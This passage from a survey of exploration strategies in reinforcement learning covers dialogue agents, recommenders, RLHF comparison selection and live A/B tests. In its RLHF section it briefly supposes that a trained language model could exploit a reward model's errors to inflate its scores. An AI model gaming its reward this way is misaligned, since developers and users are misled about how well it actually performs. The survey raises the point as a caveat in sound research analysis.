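| Noisy network | 73% | 30% | 26% |

The noisy network led on the cinema task for the first half of training and then fell behind, and it did badly throughout on the other two tasks. A little random exploration helped a lot on the cinema task, although Lipton and colleagues had found no benefit from it there. The agent with an epsilon of 0.05 eventually learned a better policy than the purely greedy one, but it served its early users less well. After a tenth of the training, it succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 35% for the greedy agent.

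### Agents built on language models

When the agent is a language model, an action is a whole reply instead of one of 39 set moves. Choosing replies uniformly at random would mostly produce nonsense, so these agents usually explore by sampling from replies to which the model assigns high probability, most of which make sense. This removes much of the harm of epsilon-greedy, but the agent rarely tries anything that its earlier training made improbable.

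Zhang and colleagues use uncertainty to decide when their agent should think for longer. A fast policy handles familiar situations. A slower one drafts three possible sequences of actions and takes the first action of the most promising. The agent switches to the slower policy when

$$n_t(c) < \tau\sqrt{\log T} \quad \text{or} \quad p_t < \kappa$$

where $n_t(c)$ counts earlier visits to similar situations, $T$ is the total number of training steps, $p_t$ is the fast policy's confidence, and $\tau$ and $\kappa$ are thresholds. In an unfamiliar situation the user thus gets a more careful answer, not a gamble. After a tenth of the training, the largest version completed 65% of cinema bookings, and by the end 90%. Uncertainty explains only part of this lead over the DQNs, because the fast policy first learned from expert dialogues, and another language-model agent in the comparison scored 42%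 from the start.

*ATPO* applies the idea to medical conversations. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models to question a simulated patient before answering a multiple-choice question about the case. At each point $x$ in the conversation, the agent drafts $N$ replies, estimates a value $\hat{Q}_i$ for each, and computes

$$U(x) = \alpha\left|V(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\hat{Q}_i\right| + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Var}_i\left[\hat{Q}_i\right]$$

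where $V(x)$ is the value it had predicted for that point and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. If $U$ exceeds a threshold, the agent continues the conversation from all $N$ replies. Otherwise it usually continues from one chosen at random. This beat standard reinforcement learning methods, and a model with eight billion parameters scored 0.92 percentage points higher than OpenAI's much larger but older GPT-4o.

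The variance term measures how much value depends on the choice of reply, not epistemic uncertainty in the sense that matters for exploration. If the agent knew for certain that one reply was worth 10 and another 0, the variance would be 25 even though there was nothing left to learn. The variance is still a sensible guide to where to use computing time. The method also requires a simulated patient, because a person can't return to an earlier turn of a conversation and hear a different question.

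*UserRL* (2025) found that models needed supervised training on example conversations before reinforcement learning with simulated users could improve them, much as the earlier ticket-booking agents needed seeded successes. The resulting agents did well with other simulators and, in some tests, with real people. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model trained with simulated users who withheld information began to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations, and its developers had to add penalties to stop it. *MIMESIS* (2026) tries to make simulators more realistic by training them on human conversations and users' explanations of why they sent each message.

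Other researchers have returned to learning from people. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on a fixed collection of real conversations and left learning during live use to future work. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) update a personal agent while it is in use, based on users' corrections, repeated requests and explicit feedback. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) learns from follow-up messages and from what customers eventually bought, a signal that requires no rating.

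Polite users can mislead agents that learn from their reactions. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulations of a small language model that attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts judged successful. Some versions used a separate model to judge success from the user's reaction. One such model counted polite thanks as approval, and three of the five agents that relied on it collapsed after learning from failures on the first night. A stricter model, which ignored unclear reactions, kept four of five agents close to the best achievable level for two weeks, but by day 60 they were no better than agents that judged their own work. In customer-service tasks where users could not see whether the agent had done what they asked, 80% of the attempts the agent learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

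The users in these simulations were programs, but the bias resembles the one Gašić and colleagues measured in live callers. Because of this bias, exploration also does harm that the usual regret calculations omit. If 57% of failures are counted as successes, an agent that fails in 20 of 100 conversations adds about 11 false successes to its training data. If exploration raises the failures to 30, it adds about 17, and later users talk to an agent that has learned from these errors.

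## Tests on logged data and simulated feedback

A simulated customer like the one that trained the ticket-booking agent behaves only as its programmers expected customers to behave. A service that already has users can instead test an exploration rule on records of what real people did, so that the agent's mistakes affect nobody. Its designers can replay the records, build a simulator from them, or train a model of people's preferences to respond in their place. But the records contain only people's responses to what they saw, and each way of estimating how they would have responded to something else has its own bias.

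### Replaying a log of random choices

A news site can log which article it showed each visitor and whether the visitor clicked, but not how the visitor would have responded to a different article chosen by a new algorithm. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, address this problem by using a log in which the site picked every article uniformly at random. Their method, which *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) had already outlined, goes through the log one visit at a time. When the algorithm picks the article that the site showed, it receives the visitor's response and learns from it. Otherwise, the method skips the visit.

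With $K$ articles, each logged visit is kept with probability $1/K$, whatever the algorithm has learned. Li and colleagues proved that $T$ kept visits follow the same probability distribution as $T$ live ones, provided that visitors arrive independently from an unchanging population. Collecting $T$ such visits takes $KT$ logged visits on average. Their log covered about 40 million visits to Yahoo!'s front page, with about 20 articles available at a time, so about two million visits would be kept. The method suits one-step problems, but not conversations. With the ticket-booking agent's 39 actions, the first three moves would match a random log in only one dialogue out of 59,319.

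The researchers also measured the click rates of three recommendation models both live and by replay, and the two rankings agreed closely. This supports replay as a way to measure click rates, but it doesn't compare exploration rules, because all three models learned from a separate group of visitors who saw random articles. In a replay that did compare exploration rules, an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule got about 5% more clicks per visit than epsilon-greedy with an epsilon of 0.4. Deep Q-learning usually uses a far lower epsilon of 0.05 or 0.1.

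Replay is also biased because news articles stay live for only a few hours to two days and attract fewer clicks over time. According to *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014), replay in effect speeds up time, because it discards most of the visits in each article's life. With 20 articles, replaying 24 hours of traffic gives the algorithm only as much data as 72 minutes of live traffic. This penalises algorithms that need a lot of data to learn individual tastes. The paper suggests this is probably why a simple UCB-like rule that ignored visitors' characteristics won a contest that used replay on Yahoo! data.

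Replay doesn't spare users from exploration either, since every visitor in the log received a random article. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some services cannot randomise uniformly without upsetting users. The log can also be collected with unequal probabilities, but replay then discards even more of it.

### Datasets that contain every answer

A dataset that records the reward of every possible action avoids this waste. In 2018 Riquelme and colleagues used such datasets to rank Bayesian approximations for Thompson sampling. At each step the agent saw one example, chose an action and learned only that action's reward. They summed regret over the whole run, so bad exploration counted against a method, unlike in the Atari tests that scored only the best policy. They reported regret as a percentage of a random agent's regret, averaged over 50 runs.

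| Method | Mean rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, exact posterior | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 62 |
| Neural linear | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 11.4 | 75 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 22.4 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 73 |
| Network with epsilon-greedy | 23.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 12.4 | 70 |
| Network with no exploration rule | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 12.7 | 70 |
| Dropout | 30.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 17.6 | 66 |
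| Bayes-by-Backprop | 39.8 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 22.6 | 71 |

The ranks compare more than 50 versions of the algorithms, and lower is better. The table shows the versions whose settings the researchers guessed in advance, as an operator who can't tune on live users would have to do. Epsilon-greedy did better than a network with no exploration rule, and the best neural posteriors did only slightly better than epsilon-greedy. Dropout and Bayes-by-Backprop did worse than the network with no rule. Riquelme and colleagues note that training on random batches already makes a network's estimates fluctuate, and on many of these problems that was enough exploration.

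Bayes-by-Backprop's poor result is surprising because it was the best neural method in the dialogue experiments. To find the cause, the researchers applied it to a linear model, where they could calculate the best result the method could reach. Longer training brought it closer to that result, and stopping early hurt performance far more than treating the weights as independent. Lipton and colleagues had trained their ticket-booking agent unusually heavily on each batch of dialogues, which may be why the method worked better there.

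Another of their tests suggests that too much uncertainty can do more harm than too little. Suppose two weights each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. One approximation ignores the correlation and keeps both variances at 1. Another, which Bayes-by-Backprop aims for, shrinks them to $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. In a simulation with 20 actions, the agent using the first approximation had very high regret when there were many features, because it explored in too many directions at once. The agent using the second did even better than one using the exact posterior.

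Riquelme and colleagues designed the wheel bandit to test agents on problems where exploration matters more. Each user is a random point in a disc of radius 1. A safe action always earns about 1.2 and four others usually earn 1.0, but for users further than $\delta$ from the centre, one of the four earns 50. When $\delta$ is 0.99, 2% of users are that far out. An agent that prefers the safe action and has an epsilon of 0.1 finds the large reward about once in 2,500 steps. Here, neural linear did almost ten times as well as bootstrapped networks, dropout or a network with no exploration rule.

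### An uncertainty estimate almost as simple as epsilon-greedy

In 2021, Zhu and Rigotti, in *Deep Bandits Show-Off*, offered a much simpler estimate as a "drop-in replacement" for epsilon-greedy. Their sample-average uncertainty needs only a count and a running average of squared prediction errors for each action:

$$\tau_a^2 = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i=1}^{n_a}\left(r_i - \hat{\mu}_i\right)^2, \qquad \tilde{\mu}_a \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\hat{\mu}_a(x),\ \frac{\tau_a^2}{n_a}\right)$$

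Here $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$, $r_i$ is a reward it received, and $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the network's prediction of that reward. For a new user $x$, the agent draws a value $\tilde{\mu}_a$ for every action and takes the action with the highest value. If the predictions for an action are typically off by 3, the standard deviation of the draw is 1 after nine trials and 0.1 after 900. Instead of drawing at random, a UCB version adds a bonus of $\sqrt{\tau_a^2 \ln n / n_a}$, where $n$ is the number of steps so far.

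Zhu and Rigotti tested the method on seven of the datasets from the 2018 study. One of its versions had the lowest regret on each, and the neural versions ran more than ten times as fast as neural linear. Their epsilon-greedy network did remarkably badly, though, compared with the untuned one from 2018:

| Dataset | Sample-average sampling | Epsilon-greedy, 2021 study | Epsilon-greedy, 2018 study |
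|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2.2 | 26.7 | 5.0 |
| Statlog | 0.6 | 40.2 | 2.1 |
| Covertype | 27.5 | 88.9 | 27.4 |
| Financial | 5.6 | 85.9 | 12.4 |
| Jester | 61.0 | 93.2 | 69.7 |

The two studies' figures for neural linear are much closer, at 1.3 and 0.9 on Statlog and 10.2 and 11.4 on Financial. The weak baseline therefore probably explains much of the gap between the new method and epsilon-greedy. The new method still has lower regret than the 2018 baseline on four of the five datasets and ties with it on Covertype.

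The estimate depends on the action but not on the user, which is a weakness for services with varied users. After suggesting late showings to 10,000 couples, a booking agent would also be confident about suggesting them to school groups. The method performed best on the wheel bandit for most values of $\delta$, but neural linear outperformed the method's neural version at $\delta = 0.99$, where the users who need a different action are rarest.

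Zhu and Rigotti developed the method only for one-step problems. In a deep Q-network, it would ignore uncertainty about later steps, as neural linear does.

### News clicks and video ratings

In 2023, Zhu and Van Roy tested their epinet recommender on two larger datasets. One came from Microsoft's news service. At each of 375,000 steps, the agent saw a user and the articles the service had shown them at one moment, and picked one article. The log records which of these articles the user clicked, so every choice had a known outcome. The other dataset contains ratings for 99.6% of the possible pairings of 1,411 users with 3,327 videos, and the agent could choose any video.

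| Exploration | News: click rate | News: interactions to reach 20% | Videos: average rating | Videos: interactions to reach 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | never reached | not tested | not tested |
| Epsilon-greedy | 18.2% | never reached | 2.42 | 4,500 |
| UCB on the last layer | 20.3% | 268,000 | 2.47 | 4,000 |
| Ensemble | 20.9% | 142,000 | 2.55 | 2,400 |
| Epinet | 21.9% | 145,000 | 2.58 | 2,100 |
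| Epinet recommender | 22.8% | 62,000 | 2.62 | 1,700 |

In every row but the last, the click rates and ratings come from the same standard network, and the interaction counts come from each method's best network. On the news data, epsilon-greedy did barely better than no exploration. Adding an epinet to the same network gave 20% more clicks than epsilon-greedy, or about 14,000 more over the whole run.

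The epinet recommender needed 56% fewer interactions than the ensemble on the news data and 29% fewer on the videos. Its redesigned network seems to account for most of the reduction on the news data, since an epinet on a standard network needed slightly more interactions than the ensemble. Network design mattered even more on the videos, where replacing a plain network with the standard one raised epsilon-greedy's average from 1.41 to 2.42, a much larger gain than any exploration method produced on the standard network.

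The complete records make these comparisons precise but omit much of what makes exploration risky. Microsoft's recommender had already selected the articles in each set, so even a random choice was plausible. An agent that could show any article might do more harm by choosing randomly, or discover more by exploring. Each step also draws a user at random, so no user leaves because of a bad suggestion. Zhu and Van Roy note that the video ratings date from slightly different times, which makes them a less rigorous substitute for live responses.

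### Feedback that arrives after several suggestions

Sometimes a user responds only after a series of suggestions, for instance by rating a news service after using it for a while. *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2023) illustrates this difficulty using the example of a service that offers two kinds of content. A user who receives the right kind $T$ times in a row is satisfied. After any other sequence, the user leaves without giving feedback.

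As in DeepSea, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling based only on immediate rewards need on the order of $2^T$ visits to find the right sequence. One-step UCB never finds it, because showing one kind of content lowers the bonus for that kind, and the agent keeps alternating between the two. An agent that keeps one draw for a whole visit needs two visits on average, if its prior assumes that one kind is always right.

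Without that prior knowledge, agents with deep exploration still learned a ten-step version of the task within 100 visits. Over the whole run, agents with an epinet satisfied the user in 71% of visits and those with an ensemble in 59%, while epsilon-greedy and the one-step methods never succeeded.

Zhu and Van Roy then used two simulators built from commercial data. Virtual-Taobao imitates shoppers on a large Chinese site, including when they leave, and offers the agent 100 items at each step. RL4RS, which comes from a game's recommendation system, offers 284 sets of items and runs ten users at once. The table gives the average total reward per visit during learning, over 2,000 visits in the shop and 1,000 in the game:

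| Exploration | Online shop | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 1.1 | 95 |
| One-step Thompson sampling | 6.6 | 111 |
| One-step UCB on the last layer | 9.4 | 121 |
| Deep exploration, ensemble | 11.5 | 136 |
| Deep exploration, epinet | 16.6 | 147 |

One-step UCB achieved about half of the total improvement over epsilon-greedy in both simulators, without deep exploration. In the shop, deep exploration with an ensemble added only 2 points, and replacing the ensemble with an epinet added another 5. The quality of the uncertainty estimate therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as planning several steps ahead.

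These scores count the reward that users gave while the agent was learning, so they directly reflect the reward lost to exploration, as far as the simulators are accurate. Li and colleagues had warned that any simulator built from logs has the errors of its model. These errors are especially serious in tests of exploration, because an exploring agent is designed to try suggestions that the old recommender seldom made. The log contains little data on those suggestions, so the simulator has to extrapolate how people would respond to them.

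### Choosing which answers to compare

Developers of language models collect preferences by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to write answers that score highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues tested whether uncertainty-guided exploration could reduce the number of human choices needed.

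The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from real human choices, took the place of the people. If it scored two answers at $R_1$ and $R_2$, the simulated person preferred the answer with score $R_1$ with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

so an answer that scored one point higher won 73% of the time.

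The study compared four ways of learning. Offline training collects all the choices between the original model's answers, then fits the reward model and improves the language model. Periodic training repeats this from scratch after every 25,600 choices, with new answers from the improved model. Online training updates both models after every 64 choices. The exploring version does the same, but uses its uncertainty to decide which answers to compare.

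For each prompt, the exploring version writes 16 answers. An ensemble of 100 reward heads, each with its own fixed random network, predicts the outcome of every possible comparison. The agent asks about the pair on which the heads disagree most:

$$\arg\max_{Y,Y'} \ \mathrm{Var}_{z}\left[\,p(Y \succ Y' \mid X, z)\,\right]$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ and $Y'$ are two answers, and $z$ selects a head. If half of the heads give an answer a 90% chance of winning and the rest give it 10%, the variance is 0.16. If every head gives it 50%, the variance is zero, even though the result is a coin toss. The rule therefore responds to epistemic uncertainty and ignores aleatoric uncertainty. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the agent chose to compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive." with "Positive sentiment."

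With fewer than 20,000 choices, the exploring version matched what offline training achieved with 200,000. This tenfold reduction combines the effects of online updating and uncertainty estimates. Only the comparison between the online and exploring versions isolates the effect of uncertainty estimates, because both versions update equally often. Online training did much better than offline training without any uncertainty estimate, and the exploring version did better still. Asghari and colleagues plot both curves but do not separately quantify the contribution of uncertainty. The commentary *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* also interprets the results as showing that online and periodic training help but do not close the gap with the exploring version. Online training also needed a small positive constant in the training signal to prevent performance from eventually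 collapsing.

The abstract also predicts a 1,000-fold saving, with one million choices doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used only 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each version's win rate $w$ after $n$ choices:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The projected saving depends heavily on the ratio between the two values of $b$. Given the match between 20,000 and 200,000 choices, a 1,000-fold saving at one million choices requires a ratio of about 2.2. A ratio of 2 would give a 500-fold saving, and a ratio of 1.5 would give about a 70-fold saving.

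The simulated feedback may overstate how well all of the trained models perform. The same reward model supplied the choices and determined the final win rates, so a language model that learned to exploit the reward model's errors would score well. The learner also assumed the simulator's formula for turning scores into choices. Real people may not follow that formula, and they may disagree with one another.

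The test measures sample efficiency, not regret. The agent picks the most informative pair without considering how good the answers are, whereas Russo and Van Roy's information-directed sampling weighs what an agent learns against the reward it gives up. Ignoring answer quality makes sense with paid raters, but a user who wanted an answer would often receive a pair in which at least one was wrong. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which adds an exploration bonus to the language model's training objective, measures performance by regret, defined in terms of preferences.

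The uncertainty in this experiment is about the reward for a single answer, not about a Q-function over several steps, so the agent doesn't need to work out whether a question asked now will lead to a better answer three turns later. Asghari and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work and suggest that they will require a separate model of future rewards.

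## Experiments on live services and studies of users' reactions

Logs and simulators show which suggestions people might click on, but they provide little information about how people feel when a service experiments on them. In user studies, researchers can control how much exploration each participant encounters and then ask for their opinion. Companies also run live A/B tests, in which different groups of customers receive different versions of a service. These tests involve real stakes and sometimes millions of people, but they usually record only what customers did.

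### How much randomness people tolerate

In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) asked more than 600 people to choose a film to watch from a made-up streaming service. Participants could save films to a shortlist, and a panel of five recommendations changed to match it. The researchers made six versions of the panel, with zero to five random films. According to their summary of the study, Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, they used random films to find out the worst harm exploration could do.

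With one or two random films in the panel, participants reported no significant loss of relevance, helpfulness or transparency. Beyond a fairly sharp threshold, they rated the recommendations significantly worse on all three. Clicks and additions to the shortlist also changed little when there were few random films, but dropped steeply when there were many. Because the system learns from those clicks, too much exploration also undermines the learning it is meant to improve.

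The lack of a significant effect doesn't rule out a drop in satisfaction. If the participants were spread evenly over the six versions, each version had about 100. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a smaller drop.

The threshold matters for epsilon-greedy because a service that recommends lists can apply epsilon in two ways. Suppose epsilon is 0.1 and each panel has five films. If the system decides separately for each slot, 0.9% of panels contain three or more random films. If it decides once for the whole panel, 10% of panels are entirely random. The average number of random films is the same, but the chance that a user who views 20 panels sees at least one with three or more random films is 16% with separate decisions and 88% with a single decision per panel.

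Someone who dislikes two films out of five can pick one of the others, but a customer who gets an irrelevant question from a booking agent has no other question to choose. The participants also had little to lose, since they were choosing a film from an imaginary service in a single session. Their tolerance of 40% random films therefore doesn't justify running a dialogue agent with an epsilon of 0.4.

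#### Telling users about it

Most recommenders hide their exploratory items among the genuine recommendations. Kim (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tested whether it is better to disclose them. Each of 94 paid online workers chose films with two interfaces. One interface had two lists that both mixed exploratory films with recommendations. The other put the recommendations in one list and the exploratory films in a second, labelled as exploratory.

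Participants rated the open interface higher for novelty, diversity, transparency, trust and satisfaction. They also gave significantly more feedback on the exploratory films, which the system needs to learn. Openness might therefore make exploration less harmful and more informative.

However, the open interface also gave participants a list free of exploratory films, so they could ignore the other list. Some of the improvement may come from that choice rather than from the label. The feedback may also be less representative, because people who browse a list of unfamiliar films are probably more adventurous than those who don't.

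Interviews with users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender, suggest that people vary in how much they want to explore. For *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 active users. Sixteen discussed whether the system had ever confined them to a narrow range of films, and 12 of them felt it had. Of the ten who expressed a clear attitude to this, six were neutral, saying that narrow or broad recommendations could each be useful depending on the situation. Ten of the 17 wanted suggestions of films they had never heard of but would enjoy.

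Sun and colleagues then ran a field experiment with two additions to the home page. One was a row of broader recommendations, and the other added a slider that let users set the breadth on a five-point scale. They report that access to broader recommendations improved engagement and general satisfaction, and that the degree of control and people's opinions of the interface predicted satisfaction better than the variety of their past viewing did. The broader films were still personalised, so this isn't evidence that people welcome random ones. The experiment included only people who had logged in at least 12 times in 2021, which leaves out anyone who had given up on the service early.

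### Deep Q-learning in a news app

In *DRN*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested a deep Q-learning agent in a commercial news app for a month. They divided the app's 64,610 users in that period among ten algorithms, about 6,500 to each. Each request for news produced a list of 20 articles. The reward combined clicks with a small bonus for "user activeness", a score that rises when a reader returns to the app and decays while the reader is away. The agents had trained on six months of logs before the test.

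Zheng and colleagues expected both standard forms of exploration to harm recommendations in the short term. Epsilon-greedy might recommend completely unrelated articles, and an upper confidence bound (UCB) method can't estimate an article's value accurately until it has tried the article several times. This delay is a serious problem for news, since articles in their data received their last click an average of 4.1 hours after publication.

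Their alternative is dueling bandit gradient descent, which makes a slightly altered copy of the Q-network. If $W$ stands for the network's weights, the copy has weights

$$\tilde{W} = W + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{rand}(-1,1) \cdot W$$

With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, a weight of 2 in the agent's network becomes a number between 1.8 and 2.2 in the copy. Both networks rank the available articles, and the reader sees a list that mixes the two rankings. If the copy's articles get a better response, the agent moves its weights a little towards the copy's. Because the two networks are so similar, the exploratory articles are usually ones that the agent already rates fairly highly. The method doesn't estimate uncertainty, so the copy may differ from the original even where the agent's estimates are already reliable.

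The table shows the share of recommended articles that readers clicked, and how similar the clicked articles were to one another. Lower similarity means people read more varied news.

| Agent | Click rate | Similarity of clicked articles |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, clicks only, no exploration | 1.11% | 0.194 |
| With activeness reward, no exploration | 0.89% | 0.171 |
| With activeness reward and epsilon-greedy | 0.83% | 0.191 |
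| With activeness reward and altered copy | 1.13% | 0.122 |
| Linear model with UCB and learned features | 0.85% | 0.132 |

Adding epsilon-greedy lowered the click rate by about 7%, while the altered copy raised it by 27%. Random articles did not broaden people's reading either. Zheng and colleagues suggest that readers ignored unrelated articles and went back to their usual topics.

These click rates include the exploratory articles, so they measure readers' experience while the agent was learning. This makes the test unusually relevant to how much exploration in deep Q-learning worsens users' experience. But it is weaker evidence for the altered copy than the 27% suggests. The agent that learned from clicks alone did almost as well without exploring, so the altered copy may have done little more than recover the clicks lost by adding the activeness reward. Zheng and colleagues don't state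 the epsilon they used or give margins of error for the click rates.

The test also doesn't show how uncertainty-guided exploration would have performed in a deep agent, because its two UCB agents used linear models and none of the deep agents explored according to uncertainty. The linear agent in the table got slightly more clicks than the deep agent with epsilon-greedy, but fewer than a deep network without exploration. Better exploration may have compensated for the linear agent's weaker model, but the agents differed in too many ways to be sure.

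### Advertising on Twitter and Alibaba

An advertising system that learns only from the ads it shows may never learn how well a new campaign would do. *Deep Bayesian Bandits* (2020) describes an attempt to solve this problem on Twitter. In an A/B test, epsilon-greedy doubled the rate at which people reacted negatively to ads. In a later test, a UCB rule did not increase that rate.

This is the most direct sign from a live service that random exploration bothers people and that directed exploration can avoid the problem. It falls short of a controlled comparison, because the two rules ran in separate tests and may have explored different amounts. The live epsilon is also missing from the account, and the result is hard to interpret without it. Suppose random advertisements provoke negative reactions $k$ times as often as ordinary ones, and the ordinary ones stay as good as before. The overall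 rate then doubles when

$$(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon k = 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 1 + \frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

To account for the doubling, random advertisements would have to be three times as unwelcome as ordinary ones if epsilon were 0.5, and 21 times as unwelcome if it were 0.05. The doubling could therefore mean that random advertisements are very unwelcome or that the system showed many of them.

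The UCB rule took its uncertainty from dropout in the second-to-last layer of the click-prediction network. Dropout is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, but it takes little computation. The developers first compared several methods in a simulation built from 120 people's ratings of 300 advertisements, where UCB did better than Thompson sampling. The live result suggests that even a crude uncertainty estimate can keep the worst advertisements away from users. A UCB score depends mostly on the estimated value, so an advertisement with a very low estimated value is rarely shown.

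However, revenue stayed flat with directed exploration, and the product's main measures did not improve. The test supports the claim that directed exploration does little harm, but does not show that it produces a gain an operator can see within the length of a test.

Alibaba's advertising platform also ran a live A/B test of uncertainty-guided exploration, which lasted two weeks. *Exploration in Online Advertising Systems with Deep Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2020) describes the method, which places a Gaussian process on top of a neural network's features. For each advertisement this gives a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$ for the click prediction, before a function $\sigma$ converts it to a probability. The UCB version ranks advertisements by

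$$\sigma\left(\mu + \kappa\sqrt{\Sigma}\right) \times \text{bid}$$

where $\kappa$ sets the degree of optimism. Suppose an established advertisement has a known click probability of 3%, and a new one with the same bid has a $\mu$ of −4 and a variance of 1. At its mean, the new one has a click probability of 1.8% and would lose. With a $\kappa$ of 1, its score rises to 4.7% and it wins the place.

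In this formula, the bid matters as much as the uncertainty. If two new advertisements have the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, the system explores the one with the higher bid, whether or not users would learn to like the other. According to the paper, a system can also explore without using uncertainty in its ranking if its prior assigns new advertisements a high click rate. The system then shows them until the results lower the estimate, much like a Q-learner that starts with optimistic values.

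### Finding an audience for new videos

Facebook Reels, a short-video service, has a similar problem with new videos. Only about 1% of recommendations lead to a like. If a video has a 1% chance of getting a like each time it is shown, there is a 37% chance that none of its first 100 viewers like it. Even for a video with a 2% chance, that figure is 13%. A system that ranks videos by its current estimates may therefore stop showing a good video before enough people have seen it to judge how likeable it is.

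*Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tested Thompson sampling with an epinet on this service. For every request, the system drew one random index and proposed the new videos that scored highest with it. A separate ranking model then chose which videos to show from these proposals and those of other systems. This limits the harm of a bad proposal, although Facebook also sets aside a quota for new videos.

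The test lasted five days, with about 12 million users in each group. The comparison group used a greedy system that always recommended the videos with the highest estimates. Jeon and colleagues measured the results on videos with fewer than 10,000 impressions, counting an impression when a video was on screen for at least a quarter of a second. The epinet raised impressions for these videos by 17% overall. It gave far more impressions to the least-seen videos and modestly fewer to those with more impressions.

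Likes per impression rose along with impressions, most of all for the least-seen videos, and so did the share of videos that people watched to the end. This suggests that the epinet showed new videos to suitable viewers. Extra impressions alone wouldn't be evidence of this, because they are easy to get by showing new videos to people who don't want them. Watch score, which records whether someone watched a reasonable amount of a video, improved less, and the improvement was less often statistically significant.

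The cause of these gains is less certain than the gains themselves. The greedy system matched users to videos with a simple product of learned features. The epinet system used the same features but added a network that combined them in more complex ways, and the epinet was only one part of that network. The two systems therefore differed in their ability to predict as well as in how they explored. In Zhu and Van Roy's test on logged news clicks, redesigning the network seemed to matter more than choosing between an ensemble and an epinet. Oddly, the smallest gain was in watch score, the only measure on which the additional network was trained. Testing a greedy version of the larger network would have separated the two effects.

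The reported results also cover only new videos. Each new video shown takes the place of something else, possibly an established video that the user would have enjoyed more. Higher engagement per new video is encouraging, but measuring the full effect on users would require data on their engagement with everything they saw.

### How rare a direct comparison is

Live tests that compare uncertainty-guided with random exploration under equal conditions seem rare. Twitter tried both, but in separate tests. Several algorithms ran at once on the news app, but the deep explorer that succeeded there did not use uncertainty estimates. Facebook compared an epinet against a system without deliberate exploration, which shows whether exploring can help but not whether the uncertainty estimates are necessary. A fair test would give both methods the same network and the same number of exploratory suggestions,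 and run them over the same period.

Most live systems, including those at Twitter, Alibaba and Facebook, are also one-step contextual bandits. The news app used Q-learning, but with a discount factor of 0.4, so a click two steps ahead counted only 0.16 times as much as an immediate click. None of these tests shows whether deep exploration works on real users. The restaurant information system of Gašić and colleagues learned from whole conversations with live callers, but the study had no epsilon-greedy group for comparison.

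### What an ordinary A/B test misses

Even a fair comparison could be misleading if it ran as an ordinary A/B test. Such tests of exploration often show neutral or even negative effects on engagement, partly because they are usually too short for users to benefit from what the system learns. A longer test would not necessarily solve the problem, because the comparison group can benefit from that learning too.

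Suppose half of a video service's users get an exploring system and half get a greedy one, and both systems learn from the same data. The exploring group sits through some poor new videos and discovers a few excellent ones, which the greedy system then recommends to its own users. If the poor videos lower each exploring user's satisfaction by 2 points and the excellent ones raise everyone's by 3, the exploring group gains 1 point and the greedy group gains 3. Comparing the groups makes exploration look like a 2-point loss, although introducing it for everyone would produce a 1-point gain.

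This kind of leakage was possible in the Facebook test, since both models trained on pooled data from many systems. Jeon and colleagues hypothesize that it mattered little, because the learned features of different users were far enough apart that data from one group had little effect on predictions for the other. They did not test this hypothesis. If leakage did occur, the true benefit of exploration would be larger than they measured.

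One remedy is to split the videos as well as the users. Each new video is available to only one group of users, and each system learns only from its own group's data. The exploring system's discoveries then benefit only the group that received the exploratory recommendations. The operator can count how many videos in each group later attract an audience through ordinary recommendations rather than exploration.

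The exploring system's share of new videos also needs to match its share of users. If it serves 5% of users but can choose from every new video, each video gets only a twentieth of the exploration it would get if the whole service explored. Many good videos would then remain undiscovered, and the experiment would understate the benefit of exploration. Limiting the system to 5% of the new videos keeps the amount of exploration per video realistic.

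A larger stock of good videos is valuable only if users benefit from it, so the operator has to show that they do. Live experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users have linked growth in the stock of videos to users' longer-term experience of the service. The platform's operator also tested neural linear exploration, which estimates uncertainty by regression on the network's last layer.

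A service could enlarge its stock of good videos by reserving a few places for new ones, without estimating uncertainty. Growth in the stock is therefore evidence for exploring, but not for a particular way of choosing what to explore. Uncertainty estimates would justify their added complexity only if they helped the service find more good videos from the same number of exploratory views, or find as many while showing users fewer bad ones.

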